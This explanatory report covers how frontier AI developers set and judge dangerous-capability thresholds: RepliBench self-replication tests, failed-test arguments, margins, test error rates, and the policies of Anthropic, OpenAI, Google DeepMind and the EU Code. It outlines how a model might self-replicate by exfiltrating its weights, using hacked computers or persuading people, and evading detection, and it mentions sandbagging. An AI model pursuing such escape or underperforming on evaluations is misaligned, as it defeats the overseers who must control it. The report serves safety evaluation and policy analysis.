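In OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

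Doubling the rate of progress would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold increase that OpenAI treats as a sign of a Critical model. A model could reach OpenAI's High level without independently completing any research project, because an assistant can be very useful while someone else directs the research.

OpenAI's tests in 2025 included reproducing machine-learning papers, competing in machine-learning contests, recreating code changes made by its engineers, and diagnosing problems that had held up major internal projects. The last test comes closest to real research, because OpenAI's own staff had found the problems difficult. But none of these tests measures a model's effect on a researcher's output, which defines OpenAI's High capability threshold.

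EconoTimes reported in November that OpenAI had placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the High level for self-improvement. Naam shows why this classification isn't evidence of near-complete automation. In OpenAI's data on everyday research work, the length of task that its models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

### Could a model keep itself running?

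An AI system operating outside anyone's control would need to do more than research. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights out of a developer's systems, setting up copies on other computers, and keeping them running for a long time. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups, with several groups for each part.

AISI tested five models and found that none posed a credible threat of self-replication. The models could rent computers from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy model weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some providers require and to set up copies that would last. The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest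 versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine groups.

Models improved quickly after that. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, two leading models had success rates above 60% on its self-replication tests. AISI still thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed.

A model can score well on each of the four parts and still perform very poorly on the whole. If it succeeds in about 7% of independent attempts at a task, it has a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Suppose it has that success rate on one essential task from each part. With one attempt at each task, it would complete all four about twice in 100,000 tries. With ten attempts at each and no penalty for failure, the chance rises to about 6%. The chance in a real attempt would probably fall between these figures, because some failures would be harmless and others would alert the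 developer.

A model that passes every separate task might still fail to complete them in sequence. An evaluator starts each task from a clean, working set-up, but in a real attempt each stage would start from whatever the last one left behind. A model might copy its weights but be unable to afford a computer large enough to run them. It would also have to remember its plan, notice its earlier mistakes and avoid detection throughout, and a short task may not test any of these abilities.

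Failing one part of RepliBench doesn't rule out self-replication either, because the parts describe a likely route and a model might find another. If it couldn't pass an identity check, it could use computers it had broken into or persuade a person to open an account. The cyber results of 2026 make the use of hacked computers more credible than it was when AISI designed the test. The July break-in at Hugging Face required some of the same skills, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's models could have set up working copies of themselves and kept them running.

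## How do developers decide whether a threshold has been crossed?

Developers used to judge that a model was below a threshold mainly by showing that it failed tests easier than causing the harm they were worried about. The leading models now pass many of those tests, so developers rely more on expert judgement and comparisons with earlier models. They sometimes apply stronger safeguards before anyone has shown that a model needs them. The model's developer nearly always makes the final decision.

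### The argument from failed tests

To rule out a dangerous ability, a developer argues in four steps:

1. It chooses tasks that anyone able to cause the real harm could also do.
2. It shows that the model fails those tasks even with strong elicitation.
3. It allows a margin for improvements before the next round of tests.
4. It concludes that the model is below the capability threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when the company released Claude Opus 4, required Anthropic to test versions without safety training, use the resources that a realistic attacker would have, and forecast how much scores might rise before the next tests. Anthropic also had to show that it hadn't overlooked some other likely route to serious harm. If it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

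The first step fails if the harm doesn't depend on the chosen tasks, as with RepliBench's identity checks, which a model might get around. Very easy tasks cause a different problem, because models soon pass them without being dangerous. One of Anthropic's tests for Opus 4 was to write a program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic had decided that a success rate below 20% would help rule out the ability to do software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials (33%), and Anthropic declared the test saturated, but this didn't show that the model could do such tasks in general. On a set of 42 software repairs, it solved 16.6 on average, less than the majority Anthropic had set as the limit.

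The second step fails if evaluators don't get the model's best performance. Anthropic also tested Opus 4 on scaled-down versions of its own research projects, where a score below 0.6 would rule out the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Opus 4 scored 0.355, lower than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected that part of the gap came from prompts tuned for the older model, so Opus 4 could probably have scored higher, though it would have needed a very large improvement to reach 0.6.

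The conclusion can also rest on too little evidence. Anthropic asked four researchers whether Opus 4 could completely automate a junior researcher's job, and none thought so. If those four were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, up to 53% of the rest could still have disagreed with them (the 95% upper confidence limit).

### How much margin is enough?

Under Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold in effective compute. This measure combines the computing used for training with improvements in algorithms.

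That margin could disappear quickly. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the improvements to prompts, tools and training methods they surveyed were each worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. If a developer tests again after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and somebody has found a new method worth a fivefold increase in the meantime, the combined gain is twentyfold.

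After the first year of its policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it replaced the number with informal forecasts because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine the right margin. Anthropic was probably right about the science, but outsiders can't check an informal forecast as easily as a fixed margin.

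Faster progress calls for a larger margin. In the earlier example, a developer with a 16-hour threshold had to act at eight hours because better scaffolds might double the horizon. If horizons also double every 3.6 months, they grow about 3.2-fold in six months, so a developer that tests twice a year would have to act at two and a half hours.

### What passing a safety test is worth

Even a good test might wrongly clear 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20% of safe ones. The chance that a given result is correct therefore depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test.

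A test might clear 10% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones. If 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, the test clears 5 dangerous models and 760 safe ones, so fewer than 1% of the cleared models are dangerous. If 500 of the 1,000 are dangerous, it clears 50 dangerous models and 400 safe ones, so 11% of the cleared models are dangerous.

| | 5% dangerous before the test | 50% dangerous before the test |
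|---|---|---|
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 0.7% | 11% |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 19% | 82% |

A small model that does worse than its predecessors might belong in the first column, while a new flagship model whose predecessor came close to the threshold fits the second better.

The right decision also depends on how harmful each error would be. If a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before testing, there will be eight safe models for every dangerous one among those cleared. The developer should therefore apply safeguards even to a cleared model if missing a dangerous model is more than eight times as bad as safeguarding a safe one unnecessarily. If the prior probability of danger is 5%, missing a dangerous model would have to be more than 152 times as bad. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the harm easily exceeds either ratio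 if the safeguards impose little burden. This is the best argument for precaution, and it is stronger when the developer has already prepared the safeguards.

If developers added a second test with the same error rates but independent errors, only 1.5% of the models that passed both tests would be dangerous, assuming even prior odds. But if both tests miss the same models, perhaps because they use the same weak scaffold, the figure stays at 11%.

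Nobody knows these error rates. To measure how often a test wrongly clears a dangerous model, evaluators would need a set of models already known to be dangerous. Models with deliberately hidden abilities are a partial substitute, but evaluators can use them only to check whether elicitation works, not whether the tasks are the right ones.

### What developers do when models pass

In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". His prediction largely held in biology. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It added that the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high, either.

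Developers can instead ask experts, who can notice weaknesses that a score hides, such as a plan that no laboratory could carry out. But outsiders can't easily check the experts' judgement. Anthropic, for example, relied mainly on experts to decide whether Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed its threshold for novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* points out that the newest automated test for that threshold had appeared in May, about four months before the release. For automated research, the experts may be the developer's own staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that because Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, Anthropic relied on a survey of only 16 staff members.

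Developers can also compare the new model with an earlier one. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to clear a model by comparison. The developer can show that the model is broadly weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards, or that it is similar to one made safe by specific safeguards and will have the same safeguards. Comparison takes little effort and works well for models behind the frontier, but it works badly for the strongest model yet, which has no stronger predecessor. It can also miss a new kind of ability that ordinary benchmarks don't measure, such as interpreting video from a laboratory.

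A developer that always compares a model with its immediate predecessor can also miss a large cumulative improvement. If it accepts a 15% improvement each time as "similar", six releases compound to a 2.3-fold improvement. Comparing each new model with a fixed reference model avoids this.

A developer can also stop trying to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability and treat it as if it had crossed the threshold. The developer then needs evidence that its safeguards would stop people from using that capability. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help from the public product, and that it could find and fix any successful attack quickly. The policy set no passing score for these tests.

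Even after applying the stronger safeguards as a precaution, Anthropic still had to show that the model was far enough below the next threshold up. Its decisions that recent models reach CB-1 but not CB-2 follow the same pattern.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the clearest example of a developer acting without proof that a model had crossed a threshold. The threshold was an earlier version of CB-1 that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed a set of protections called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. Anthropic applied these protections to Opus 4, though *Activating ASL-3 Protections* states that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them.

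Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wasn't claiming to know the model was risky, but "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it ...".

Ho and Berg asked how Anthropic had reached this view in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. One important piece of evidence was a planning trial. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

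A technical primer, *Claude 4*, reports scores of 25% for the internet group and 63% for the group with Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 points. This 2.53-fold uplift was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as the limit for acceptable risk, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

This was the right way to read such a small trial. If the 13 points are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 1.7 to 3.6, and the limit of 2.8 is well inside it. If they are margins of error, the interval is wider. A developer that looked only at whether 2.53 was below 2.8 would have treated a very uncertain result as a clear one. The trial measured written plans, so even an uplift of 3.6 wouldn't have shown that a novice could make the weapon.

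Preparation made the decision easier. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need the stronger protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began to implement them anyway because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold. The protections included classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model writes, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy a large model.

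Anthropic deliberately kept the protections narrow. It wanted to block help with long, multi-step weapons work, and didn't try to stop every jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safeguards) or hide individual facts that are easy to find elsewhere. It also accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block harmless questions.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers didn't run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026, a gap Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. This doesn't show that any contractor sought help with a weapon, but it does show that developers who rely on safeguards need to check that they are switched on.

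### How Anthropic's policy has changed

Anthropic's first policy relied on tests specified in advance. From October 2024, the revised policy required Anthropic to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. If Anthropic couldn't show that the required safeguards were good enough, it still had to restrict deployment and further training.

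In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The company said that thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and that better evidence, such as laboratory trials, arrived too slowly to keep up with new models. It also argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations call for a "strong argument" that risks are low, rather than a particular score or list of controls. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them unilaterally. It commits to delaying development only when it clearly leads in highly capable models or when its competitors have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match, though it may choose to pause at other times.

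Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining its assessment of the risks, its safeguards and why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. Readers see more of the reasoning than they would from a test score, but people can disagree for months about whether an argument is strong, which is harder to judge than whether a score was missed.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. This is a fair defence of the rewrite, but it means accepting that the earlier commitments might not have held when they became burdensome.

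### How four developers set their triggers

All four of the frameworks below describe dangerous abilities in words. They differ more in how early a developer has to react.

| Framework | What triggers action | Warning or margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A described ability, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons | No fixed number; a written argument in each Risk Report |
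| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Scores on automated tests that can prompt a closer investigation |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | A "Critical Capability Level" at which the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm | An alert score, set low enough to go off before the model could reach that level between tests |
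| Shanghai AI Laboratory (July 2025) | Red line: suspend development or deployment | Yellow line: stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |

Google DeepMind's alert is the most direct attempt to build in a margin. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks in 2025, although the company concluded that the model hadn't reached the Critical Capability Level. The alert gave the company time to prepare. But the margin depends on a forecast of progress, and a sudden jump in capability between tests could still take a model past both the alert and the level.

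Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, wrote its framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework's yellow line calls for stronger safeguards, whereas Google DeepMind's alert mainly calls for a plan. In its 2025 tests of leading models, the laboratory found none over a red line, but it couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. Anthropic took much the same position on Opus 4.

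OpenAI's two levels differ in when safeguards are required. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, a Critical model needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to meet new legal requirements, but kept this framework as the foundation. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides.

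The frameworks also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons takes into account the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents the drift that comes from comparing each model only with the last, but it makes testing harder because people in a trial today can't easily forget what they have learned from newer tools.

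Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the cyber tiers in its system cards don't trigger anything under it. OpenAI's policy does have one, and GPT-6 Astra crossed it. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), cyber was nevertheless the biggest reason for changes in that report. Mowshowitz understands Anthropic's argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough by themselves to warrant a threshold, but finds the omission odd. The argument looks weaker after what models did to real companies in 2026.

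### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and build in a safety margin for uncertainty.

The Code is more specific about elicitation than most company policies. Evaluators must reduce the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, including sandbagging. The Code suggests methods such as using more computing power during a test, better scaffolds and tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning. At a minimum, elicitation must match what the relevant malicious users could do, and the tests must match how people are expected to use the model.

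This requirement is close to what would make a failed test evidence that the model lacks the capability. But a developer can meet the requirement with far less work if it assumes its attackers are amateurs rather than a state, so the choice of attacker matters as much as the standard of elicitation.

The requirement for measurable levels also conflicts somewhat with Anthropic's move towards relying on strong arguments. Anthropic handles legal requirements in a separate compliance framework, so it may use more definite measures for regulators than for its voluntary policy.

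### Vague and moving thresholds

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving them a measurable meaning.

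The scores are somewhat harsh, because AI developers have had only a few years to develop their methods and the study measured written commitments rather than what the companies do. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. But a company that adopted the best practice found in the group would have scored 54%, so lack of time doesn't explain all of the gap.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly calls OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks vague, and finds it very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse have to provide. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise, such as one to take "appropriate" action.

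Developers reply that exact tests go out of date. For example, Opus 4 saturated the file-cleaning test, so a policy tied to that score would have raised a false alarm. But a developer can replace an outdated test without giving up measurable limits. It could publish which results would change its conclusion before testing each new model.

Critics are also suspicious of policy changes made as models approach a threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect eight days before the release of Opus 4, removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop. Around the time of the release, Obsolete published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the threat from novices depends on many people getting access to an unprotected model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft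 by an employee.

Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, and its threshold for automated research in both April and July. The July version clarifies that the research threshold isn't met if AI greatly speeds up the work but overall progress stays constant because other sources of progress are slowing. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, and the definition should match that aim. But each revision came when the company had a growing stake in whether the threshold had been crossed. Publishing the verdict under both the old and the new wording would let readers see whether a change had affected the decision.

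### Who checks the decision, and who pays?

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, only when the case depends heavily on risks that other developers are already creating. Stelling and colleagues found even less oversight elsewhere. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audits, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero.

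Anthropic must get an outside review if a model has reached the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. But Anthropic itself decides whether the model has reached the threshold. If it wrongly decides that the model hasn't, the review might not happen, even though this is the mistake outsiders most need to catch. The Trust can ask for a review even when the policy doesn't require one, and Anthropic has commissioned some reviews before its policy required them.

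External reviews can affect what a developer reports. METR published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, and expected the company to revise the public version in line with the updated review. Under Anthropic's current policy, reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. They may publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information, but they can't stop a release.

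Outside testers have less protection. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". Some testers also have to share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use, which makes it hard to do the long runs and use the large token budgets that a serious search for dangerous abilities needs.

Difficult tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked to build a cyber test based on serious, unpublished flaws. Canal told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that buyers include the Russian and North Korean governments. To bring the upper limit on a model's success rate below 5%, evaluators need 59 failures on independent targets. At those prices, the flaws alone would cost about $3 million to $6 million. One AI company replied that its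 model could search the open internet for new flaws by itself. That would save money, but a failed search would be hard to interpret.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks testing just before release is too late, because a capable model could already do harm during training or internal tests. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation, supports this. Earlier testing would also give developers more time to prepare safeguards. However, a model may gain abilities later in training, so a developer that clears it early needs a larger margin or a second round of tests.
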